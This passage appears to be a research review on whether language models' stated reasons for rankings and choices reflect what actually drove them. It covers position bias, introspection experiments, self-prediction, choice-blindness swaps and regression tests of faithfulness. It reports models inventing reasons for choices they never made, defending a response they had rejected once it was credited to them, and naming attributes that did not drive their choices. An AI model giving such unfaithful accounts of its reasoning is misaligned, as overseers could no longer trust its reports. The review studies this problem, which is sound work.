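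Bito, Ren and He (2026) report the most useful experiment for judging the Qwen3 results in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. They had three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters rank films and books for users, and read the ranking from the models' probabilities, so the same input always gave the same ranking. These models would score a perfect 1.000 on the measure that Zheng and colleagues used. Bito and colleagues then shuffled each list of 25 items 20 times and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. At 0.58, two rankings of the same 25 items put about 63 of the 300 pairs in opposite orders.

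The direction of the effect varies. When Bito and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on films, items near the start of the list were less likely to reach the top five. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, ranked the correct item higher when it came first in the list than when it came tenth or twentieth. An auditor therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

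Not every model shows a position effect. Tang and colleagues tested Gemini-3.6-Flash with the videos in different orders and found no clear link between a video's position and its chance of being ranked first. But the rankings from two identical runs agreed only at a tau of about 0.54, so the model still had no single ranking for a rationale to explain.

Rationales depend most on which items cross a cut-off. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) examined models trained to score passages, with a threshold for keeping a passage. Across ten random orders, the sets of passages that one model kept had an average overlap of 0.656. A model trained by another method reached 0.835, although the two were almost equally good at ranking. In the moral sort, reshuffling the list could likewise change which principles a model has to defend and which it has to condemn.

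Researchers can reduce the effect. Bito and colleagues combined the rankings from three shuffled lists and raised the agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80. Agreement rose further, to between 0.76 and 0.83, when they had the model pick one item, removed it, reshuffled the rest and repeated. This method takes 25 passes for 25 items and would take about 140 for the moral statements. Combining rankings also makes it harder to ask for reasons, because the model would have to explain an order assembled from several of its answers.

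### The statements without reasons

Even a perfectly stable ranking would come with reasons for only 16 of its 140 statements. The ranking orders 9,730 pairs of statements, and in 7,626 of them (78%) neither statement has a reason. The reasons best cover comparisons between the top eight and the bottom eight, which should be the easiest to make.

Harder choices can end up in the middle. One statement is that society should prioritise protecting children from harm, even if that restricts some adult freedoms. A forced ranking should bring out this kind of trade-off, but the statement is at 0 in all three human composites. The label for that column covers statements that are "ambivalent, context-dependent, or difficult to place", so a person who puts the statement there might be torn between safety and freedom, want to know which freedoms are at stake, or have no opinion.

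Alderson and colleagues describe a similar case in a study of 31 people with depression and either diabetes or heart disease. All five viewpoints in the study were neutral on the statement that the best thing for their depression was to see a health professional. The participants may have had no strong views about professional help or been ambivalent about it, and the difference matters to anyone planning a screening programme. A model's 0 is even less informative because it comes from the cutting rule alone.

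## What a model draws on when it explains a finished choice

When a model does have to give a reason for a placement, what it can draw on depends on the conversation. Let *q* be the request for the reason, which has to identify the statement and presumably its column. If the request comes in the same conversation as the ranking, the rationale is a draw

*z* ∼ *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*, *q*),

where *x* is the original prompt and *y* the ranking, as before. In a new conversation the model has only the request:

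*z* ∼ *p*(*z* | *q*).

Zheng and colleagues don't say which kind of conversation they used, so either expression could describe their models' rationales.

### Three sources of a rationale

One possible source is the model's own earlier computation. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers and produce a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. When the network processes a token, a mechanism called attention lets it use information from the activations at earlier tokens. If a model ranked the civil liberties statement 137th and has to explain this in the same conversation, it can draw on the activations from the point where it chose that statement's code. These may hold more information than the code does, because the network also used them to compute how probable every other code was. They could partly reflect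 whether the choice was clear or nearly a tie.

The computer doesn't need to have kept these activations in memory, because the same complete transcript reproduces them. As Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the tokens processed so far determine the state of a model with fixed weights. If a model reasons before it ranks and the software removes that reasoning before the next turn, the states that went with it are lost too. In a new conversation, none of the states from the ranking are available.

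The model can also evaluate the statement again. It reads that protecting civil liberties is a core moral task and responds as it would if the statement were new. This works in either kind of conversation, and it may give the right answer, because the same network is responding to the same words. It will miss anything that depended on the original task, such as the statement's place in the list or the 139 other statements it was ranked against. A model that looked at the civil liberties statement by itself would probably approve of it, and would then have to reconcile that approval with having put the statement in the bottom column.

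The remaining source is general knowledge of how people defend such placements. Training text contains many arguments that individual rights must sometimes give way to public safety, and a model can produce one without drawing on its ranking or assessing the statement. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes something similar as "moral ventriloquism". The researchers graded models' moral arguments and choices on a scale of moral development. Some models consistently argued at the highest stages, 5 and 6, while choosing actions more typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest in mid-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout and smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1. The result depends on how the researchers graded the actions, since people can defend the same action with arguments from several stages. Still, it fits the idea that models learn moral vocabulary partly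 independently of whatever governs their choices.

A single sentence of rationale may mix all three sources, and its wording won't reveal the proportions.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar's argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* is strongest as a conditional. A true account of how a ranking came about would have to refer to things such as the model's activations, weights or training data. If the model has no access to any of these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. The request may lead to a better-argued answer, but the explanation is still just more text. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they appear to explain, and thinks that even "justification" implies more reflection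 than takes place.

The sceptic could add that part of the process happens outside the network. When a random draw settles a near-tie for last place, the only record of the draw is the code that came out. There was no reason for the draw to go one way rather than the other, so even a model with perfect access to its own activations could not report one.

In a new conversation, Sarkar's premise holds for the earlier activations. A rationale can be right about them only indirectly, because the network tends to respond to the same statement in the same way. The premise is much less secure in a continuing conversation, where the model can attend to those activations. Whether it uses them has to be tested by experiment, and most of the relevant experiments came after Sarkar's paper.

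Sarkar also suggests that when someone asks a chatbot to explain itself, it could reply that it can't and instead offer arguments for and against its answer. This proposal doesn't depend on how those experiments turn out. In the moral sort, asking a model for the best case for and against putting civil liberties last would still show which norms it cites, without presenting its reply as an account of how it made the ranking.

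### What models can recover from earlier states

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use their earlier activations to judge something they appear to have written. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and the model normally answered that it was an accident.

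Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activations representing "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. This made the model more likely to accept the word as intentional. A pattern for another word worked less well, and adding the "bread" pattern after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 responded most strongly of the models in the study. The conversation's text stayed the same and only the activations differed, so the models must have used the activations. This is good evidence against the view that nothing from the earlier computation can reach a later answer.

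But in the same experiment, when Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word, it also invented an explanation for why the word had come to mind. The word had actually come from the experimenter. The earlier states helped the model judge whether it had meant to say "bread", but they did not give it a true account of why, which is what a rationale for a placement has to provide.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model had to notice a planted concept and name it before the concept had affected its text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials. The publicly released models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept, so the successes were not lucky guesses. However, the model had been told what to look for. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of the same ability, uses a prompt stating that the researcher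 will inject a thought on half of the trials. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the planted concept. A request to explain a ranking doesn't tell the model which internal states to look for.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show a model monitoring itself. In Lindsey's trials, a planted concept was the only unusual event, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have scored just as well. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access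 those models' activations. Their objection also has less force against the "bread" experiment, which used a pattern for an unrelated word as a control.

Singh and colleagues raise a different problem with an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Some of the labels came from sentences about moral and immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input predicted one kind of label as well as the models did. For the other kind, they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The models may therefore have succeeded in the original experiment by reading the sentences rather than by detecting their own activations.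 In the same way, a rationale that correctly describes a model's internal response to a moral statement may be accurate because the model inferred that response from the statement.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how hard such reports are. They used OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its weights from every stage of training. They gave it nine short sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end of this training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the disturbance a few layers later. A classifier could locate the disturbance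 much more often than chance even in untrained networks with random weights.

Information can thus be present in a model's activations long before the model can report it, and a correct report may show only that the information was easy to read from the activations. The location of an artificial disturbance among nine sentences is a simple fact that leaves a strong trace. None of these experiments shows that the reason a model ranked one moral principle 137th of 140 leaves a comparable trace, or that the model could put that reason into words.

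### Whether a model can predict itself

A model that evaluates a statement again can explain its earlier choice without access to its earlier states, as long as it responds as it did before and describes that response accurately. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a similar ability. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt, or whether they would pick the option that made more money. They then ran each prompt separately to see what the model did.

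Without training, models predicted their own behaviour little better than if they had always guessed their most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further without any questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%).

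Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its own reply internally and then work out the property it was asked about. Given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" without writing it, and answer that the second character is "u". If they are right, the model repeats the evaluation without remembering an earlier choice. That would also explain why the models could not predict properties of their own long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. A ranking of 140 codes is far longer than anything they predicted well, though they might be able to predict a choice between two statements.

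The method also gave Llama no advantage in predicting its own response to social pressure. The researchers trained models to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make a model change its answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. This matters to an auditor because a plausible rationale tends to leave out this kind of influence.

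Researchers also disagree about whether self-prediction is introspection at all. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model only because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. Binder and colleagues compared models in both directions, which rules out one model just being the better predictor, but each model could still have an advantage in predicting itself because of those differences. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways, and that they acquire it in ordinary training. It also reports that performance did not carry over easily from one task or model to another. These tests measure how well a model predicts what it would do. Models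 trained to report their own decision weights come closer to giving reasons, but a model giving a moral rationale has to identify what mattered without such training.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Shkolnikov devised a way to ask models for reasons behind a choice they had not yet made. He showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". Later he asked which option they had chosen. The text before that question was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time. Its answers were still spread across the ten options, which means no particular choice existed until the model wrote one down.

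When the prompt stated the secret choice in advance, the models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. When Shkolnikov let the program draw a choice and added it to the conversation, the models' later answers followed that choice in about 99% of cases. Their explanations followed it too, although the paper doesn't report how often. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, such as the option being even-numbered, the models repeated that reason.

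The guessing game required an explanation beginning "I chose index N because", so a model could not answer that it had no reason. The moral sort applies milder pressure, since a run fails a check if any of its 16 reasons is missing. But the guessing game involved no earlier choice, whereas a model that ranks moral statements has already written out its choices, and a computation produced each one. Shkolnikov's result shows that models will supply reasons where none existed, but not that they always do so.

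Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked models to make a choice and then misreported that choice to them. The method comes from psychology, where researchers call a failure to notice such a switch *choice blindness*. Using 200 pairs of chatbot responses, Wu asked 15 models from eight providers to pick the better response in a pair and say why. A second message asked the model to elaborate on its preference, in one of three conditions. Wu also ran a variant in which the model first answered with only a label and no reasoning.

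| What the second message did | Result |
|---|---|
| Calmly credited the model with the response it had rejected | Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0% |
| The same, after a first answer with no reasoning | Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one; six noticed nearly every time in both versions |
| Credited the model correctly, but argued that the other response was much better | The median model gave up its choice in 91.4% of trials |
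| Credited the model correctly, without pressure | Served as the control |

The median in the third row covers 13 models, because a coding error spoiled that condition for the other two.

In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 had rejected a response as "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu told the model it had preferred that response, it praised the response as direct and focused, and criticised the one it had actually chosen as a confusing tangent. Both explanations were fluent, and only the choice attributed to the model had changed.

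Such reversals were rare for most of the models, though Wu's summary makes them sound more common. It describes acceptance as surging from near zero to over 50% once the reasoning is gone, but the paper gives that result for one model, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu also reports that models accepted a false choice more readily when their preference was weak, but counts a preference as weak if the model had chosen the response that human annotators rejected, which doesn't measure how close the choice was for the model.

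Wu concludes that models detect the switch by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. Checking the transcript is still a good way to find out what one chose. A model that explains its ranking in the same conversation can do this, so it will rarely be mistaken about where it put a statement. But the transcript won't show why the model put it there unless the model wrote down its reason at the time. The third row of the table suggests that if an auditor sounds doubtful about a placement, the model may defend the opposite one.

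Seeing its earlier choice can also affect how a model evaluates the options. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude, then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although it provided no new evidence.

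The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain the original result either. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one in an easy task, the model usually corrected the mistake.

Kumaran and colleagues measured answers and confidence, not explanations, so their result may not apply to explanations. If it does, a model's explanation will be harsher on a statement when the prompt includes "you ranked this statement last" than when it includes "another model ranked this statement last". A researcher could test this by keeping the placement fixed and changing only who the ranking is attributed to.

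### People also explain choices they did not make

The reasons given by the 35 people who sorted the same statements may not be a reliable check on the models' reasons, because psychologists have doubted people's accounts of their own choices for decades. Wu recounts a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position. People instead cited differences between the stockings that did not exist.

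In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu, and many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to moral views, using a survey that changed after people filled it in so that some of their answers appeared to support the opposite position. Participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes, and some went on to defend the reversed position on a contested issue.

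Wu repeated the swap with 50 people who compared chatbot responses. Each saw 20 pairs, and for four of them, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant, after choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

The conditions made the swap hard to catch. The texts were unfamiliar, little depended on the choice, and the page did not show the two responses side by side. The justifications were also more varied than the detection rate suggests:

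| Content of the justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Stated that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Matched the response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the response the person had rejected | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Wu used language models to sort the justifications into these groups, then checked the results by hand. In about a third of the cases, people seem to have remembered what they liked about their original choice even while looking at a different text, so their reasons had some connection to that choice. In about a fifth, the reasons came from the text in front of them. A reader who didn't know about the swaps could not have told these groups apart by how sincere the justifications sounded. Wu found that justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

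A person who puts the civil liberties statement at −4 may likewise remember why, or may construct a reason on seeing the empty field. The participants in the moral sort were explaining their real placements, but Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were also explaining real choices and still gave inaccurate reasons. The human reasons can therefore serve as a comparison for the models' reasons, but not as a standard of truth.

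*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models gave for their judgments, without requiring models to reproduce every human reason. The strongest models agreed closely with the majority human verdict, but the mix of grounds they cited differed systematically from the human mix. This finding concerns the norms each group expresses and does not show whose reasons are closer to what produced the verdicts.

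The same would hold for the moral sort. Suppose most people who put civil liberties at −4 wrote that other principles were more urgent, while most models wrote that the principle endangers public safety. An auditor would have found a real difference in how people and models defend the same placement, and might well want to know where the models' argument came from. But the difference would not make the models' reasons unfaithful. A model trained on human writing could produce the reasons people usually give, whatever had led it to rank the statement last, so a close match would not make its reasons faithful either.

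## Whether the stated reason matches what drove the choice

To check whether a model's stated reason is faithful, a researcher needs evidence other than the model's own account, and the choices themselves can provide it. If the model chooses between hundreds of pairs of options, and the researcher controls how the options differ, the pattern of choices shows which differences affect its choices. The researcher can then compare those differences with the reasons the model gives.

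### How to infer a driver from choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of invented drugs, public policies or software products and asked which option in each pair would better serve a stated goal, such as patients' outcomes over five years. The prompt rated each option low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every choice involved a trade-off because neither option was better on all four. The model replied in one line with its choice and the most important attribute for that choice, such as "A. Safety". This attribute is a post-hoc rationale of a word or two, although a model that reasons first may settle on both the choice and the attribute before it writes the line.

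Each problem came in four versions, which differed in the order of the attributes and the order of the two options. The model answered each version three times. That gave 4,800 choices per topic for estimating what influenced a model's choices, and another 1,200 on new problems for testing the estimate.

Freedman and Toni then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. Code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and let *dₖ* be option A's level on attribute *k* minus option B's, which can be anything from −2 to 2. If *P* is the probability that the model chooses A, the regression is

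log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β₀* + Σ *βₖdₖ*.

Fitting the regression finds the weights *βₖ* that best match the model's choices, while *β₀* captures any tendency to choose A regardless of the attributes. An attribute's contribution to a particular choice is its weight times its difference, *βₖdₖ*. The *driver* of the choice is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

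In an invented example, the regression has produced the weights below from a model's choices between drugs, with *β₀* at zero:

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | High | Medium | 1 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | High | Low | 2 | 1.8 |
| Adherence | 0.7 | Low | High | −2 | −1.4 |
| Durability | 0.4 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |

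The contributions add up to 1.6, which makes the probability of choosing A about 83%. Suppose the model chooses A and names efficacy as its reason. Efficacy has the largest weight, but safety contributed more here because the drugs differ more on it. If both drugs had medium safety, the total would fall to −0.2 and the regression would predict B, so safety is the driver. Efficacy is not, because if both drugs had medium efficacy, the total would be 0.4 and the regression would still predict A.

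The model's answer makes some sense, because efficacy is the attribute it weighs most heavily in general. The prompt asked which attribute was most important *for that choice*, but a model could still answer the more general question, which may explain some of the mismatches.

### How often the named attribute was the driver

Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with reasoning before the answer and one with little or none. Across the eight model-setting combinations and three topics, the regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. A rule that weighted every attribute equally predicted 69.2%, so the models favoured some attributes over others. The attribute a model named matched the one that drove the choice 61.0% of the time.

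The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% partly reflects how the researchers defined the driver. When the regression wrongly predicts B, the driver is an attribute that favours B, and a model that chose A is unlikely to name it. If models only named attributes that favoured their choice, all the matches would fall within the 80.4% of cases that the regression predicted correctly, and the match rate in those cases would be 61.0/80.4, or about 76%. However, at most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, so a model that picked one of these at random would often name the driver by chance.

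Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model had chosen. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were most similar, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% where they were furthest apart. The second figure is more troubling because one attribute clearly mattered most in those cases and the model still named another.

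The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning, on software, to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning, on policies. Reasoning raised the rate on every topic for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. Ministral's match rate was lower with reasoning, and its choices were harder to predict, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model. Reasoning may usually help because a model that first writes, for example, that safety matters most can choose on that basis and then give safety as its reason.

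In two further versions of the drug problems, the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. Models named these irrelevant attributes in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and the regression rarely identified them as drivers either. This rules out random naming, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that just listed the attributes a sensible doctor would name would also leave these out.

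The researchers also asked each model, in a new conversation that did not include its choice, to score how decisive each attribute was. Among the attributes on which the options differed, the highest-scoring one matched the driver 61.3% of the time. The model could only evaluate the options again, so having just made the choice seems to have given it little advantage, although the two requests were too different for a clean comparison. The scores changed less across versions of the same problem than the named attributes did but were no closer to the driver, so a model's reasons can be consistent and still be wrong.

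### What happens when an attribute disappears

A regression can identify a pattern in choices without showing what would change them, so Freedman and Toni edited the problems. They either removed an attribute from the prompt or set it to medium for both options. They did this for three combinations of model and topic, which included 314 test cases where the named attribute differed from the driver.

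| Edit | Choice changed when applied to the driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the prompt | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

This is the best evidence that the regression identified what drove the choices more accurately than the models' explanations did. The attribute the models named also had some effect, since the choice changed in about a third of cases without it. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, because models did not always make the same choice when given the same problem again.

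A further test used six attributes of plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. Setting one attribute to medium for both plans changed GPT-5-mini's choice in 9.3% to 23.8% of cases, depending on the attribute, and changed the attribute it named as its reason in 16.9% to 43.0%. Freedman and Toni take this to suggest that reasons are less stable than choices. But a faithful model would also behave this way, because an attribute on which two plans are equal can't be the reason for preferring one of them. A model that had named that attribute should then name something else.

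The models in these experiments were fairly small. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested two larger ones, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as Llama 3.1 8B. Each model decided whether two database records described the same thing, such as the same camera, and scored how much each attribute had contributed to the decision. The scores depended on the style of prompt. For Claude and Llama, the attribute rankings from two prompts often agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5, the average was about 0.6. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring attributes, the models' scores were less reliable than those from tools that alter the input and record the effect.

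### Superficial belief

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models in their experiments acted as if they had priorities among the attributes, but could only partly state them. They call this "superficial belief", drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that having a belief depends on stable patterns in what someone says and does, whatever is going on inside. They limit the claim to choices between two options in simple, artificial problems.

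The regression is itself only a reconstruction. It assumes a weighted sum, but a model might instead refuse any drug with low safety and weigh the other attributes only if both drugs pass. Freedman and Toni acknowledge that they cannot directly observe what drove a choice, and they tried two alternatives. One allowed a difference of two levels to count for more or less than twice a difference of one. The other used a separate estimate for every combination of differences. On the main topics, the first gave the same driver as the original regression in 95.8% of cases and the second in 92.9%, and agreement with the attribute the model named stayed between 60% and 61%.

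The result therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that contributions add linearly. But all three versions identify only criteria that predict further choices. A clear mismatch is good evidence that the named attribute was not the main criterion, but a match does not show that the model has described its process.

### Repairing the stated defect

Models often explain a low placement by saying what the option lacks. A researcher can test such a reason without a regression by supplying what was missing and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with six open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile, and then said which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked.

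One question asked whether the director of *The Hole* or of *Nootrukku Nooru* had died later. Llama 3.1 8B correctly limited its answer to those two films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. But when asked what it had ruled out, it named another candidate, *The Hole in the Wall*, and gave as its reason that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi supplied the missing information by adding a false sentence to that profile, saying the director died in 2010. Asked again in a new conversation, Llama chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

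Any edit might affect a model's choice, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile, and both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. None of these changed Llama's choice in the example. Without an edit, the models repeated their original choices every time.

For each comparison of two edits, Rastogi counted the items in which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and the items in which only the second did. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second, and the *p*-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons.

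| Comparison | Models and options | Switched under the first edit only / the second only | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected profile | First three models, four options | 25 / 7 | 3.57 (1.54–8.26) | 0.021 |
| The same | Other three models, four options | 10 / 6 | 1.67 (0.61–4.59) | 1.000 |
| The same | First three models, six options | 32 / 15 | 2.13 (1.16–3.94) | 0.149 |
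| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, in an unmentioned profile | First three models, four options | 17 / 6 | 2.83 (1.12–7.19) | 0.243 |
| The same | First three models, six options | 22 / 5 | 4.40 (1.67–11.62) | 0.017 |
| Irrelevant sentence, in the rejected or an unmentioned profile | First three models, six options | 36 / 9 | 4.00 (1.93–8.30) | 0.0008 |

The first row supports the view that the stated defect mattered, and the result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. The result did not clearly recur in the other three, but they produced too few switches to rule it out. The fifth row depends heavily on one model, Mistral 7B.

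The strongest result concerns the candidate the model said it had rejected, not the reason it gave. The same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in that candidate's profile than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Models tended to name their runner-up as the rejected candidate, and the runner-up started with about twice the unmentioned candidate's probability, so a smaller push might have been enough to change the choice. Rastogi could test this explanation properly in only one model, and the results did not settle it.

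Rastogi notes that the model might also switch because the new sentence draws attention to the candidate, makes the model less certain, or looks like an edit it should respond to. The named facts and the irrelevant sentences also differed in fluency. In the one-third of items where their fluency was most similar, the first odds ratio fell to 2.00 (unadjusted *p* = 0.099). Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

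A model that doesn't switch is also hard to interpret. A defect can be a real reason for rejecting a candidate but only one of several, so repairing it would not change the choice. The question about directors concerned two films, and *The Hole in the Wall* was neither of them. Filling in a date should not have made it the answer, so Llama's switch was a mistake. Rastogi excluded cases in which the rejected candidate was correct, so a good model would usually have kept its choice even if its complaint was sincere.

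Comparing the stated reasons with the profile text is a simpler check that doesn't require rerunning a model, and it revealed a clearer failure. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact that the model said was missing.

### Models with known preferences

Freedman and Toni had to estimate what their models favoured. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they knew what the models should report. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices per character without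 showing them the weights.

The models learned the preferences well. A regression on their new choices recovered weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues then told each model to imagine making a choice and, without stating the choice, to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
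|---|---|---|
| Reports and learned weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports and weights the model already had, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Reports from the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the first row. The models' earlier choices can't explain it either, because the reports came from separate conversations. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. After training on correct reports, they accounted for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation that researchers have found in people.

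The last two rows cover new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences the researchers had not set. The improvement carried over to these characters, which matters because nobody sets the weights behind a model's ordinary choices. But because these preferences were not randomly assigned, a model may be able to guess them. It might use common sense to choose a cereal for Valjean and again to say what he would care about, so an accurate report needn't come from access to the process behind the choice.

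Even with random weights, accurate reports may not involve introspection. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth might also teach it the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Singh and colleagues point out, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that the model could then retrieve that fact without monitoring how it makes a choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used a similar set-up to examine the networks' internal computations. With enough training on choices alone, models began to report accurately, and those that did used more similar internal computations for choosing and reporting. This similarity is some evidence against a separate stored description, although a model could use one stored fact for both tasks.

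The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to predict a model's choices, since a correct stored description would be enough. It would matter if later training changed the preferences but not the description. Either way, these reports concern general weights, whereas a rationale for a placement has to identify what mattered in one case.

### Training on a test of faithfulness

Plunkett and colleagues could train models on correct reports because they had chosen the weights. For most choices, no one has a correct explanation to train on, so other researchers have trained models to do well on a test of faithfulness instead.

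Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared the words in a question that influenced a model's answer with the words that influenced its explanation. They estimated each word's influence with LIME, which alters the input, or with a method based on the network's gradients. An explanation scored well if the two rankings of words by influence were similar. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Under LIME, the average rank correlation for Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Training on only the best explanations lowered it to 0.107. Preference training also improved results on new sets of questions, by 9.5% to 14.3% for the two Llama models.

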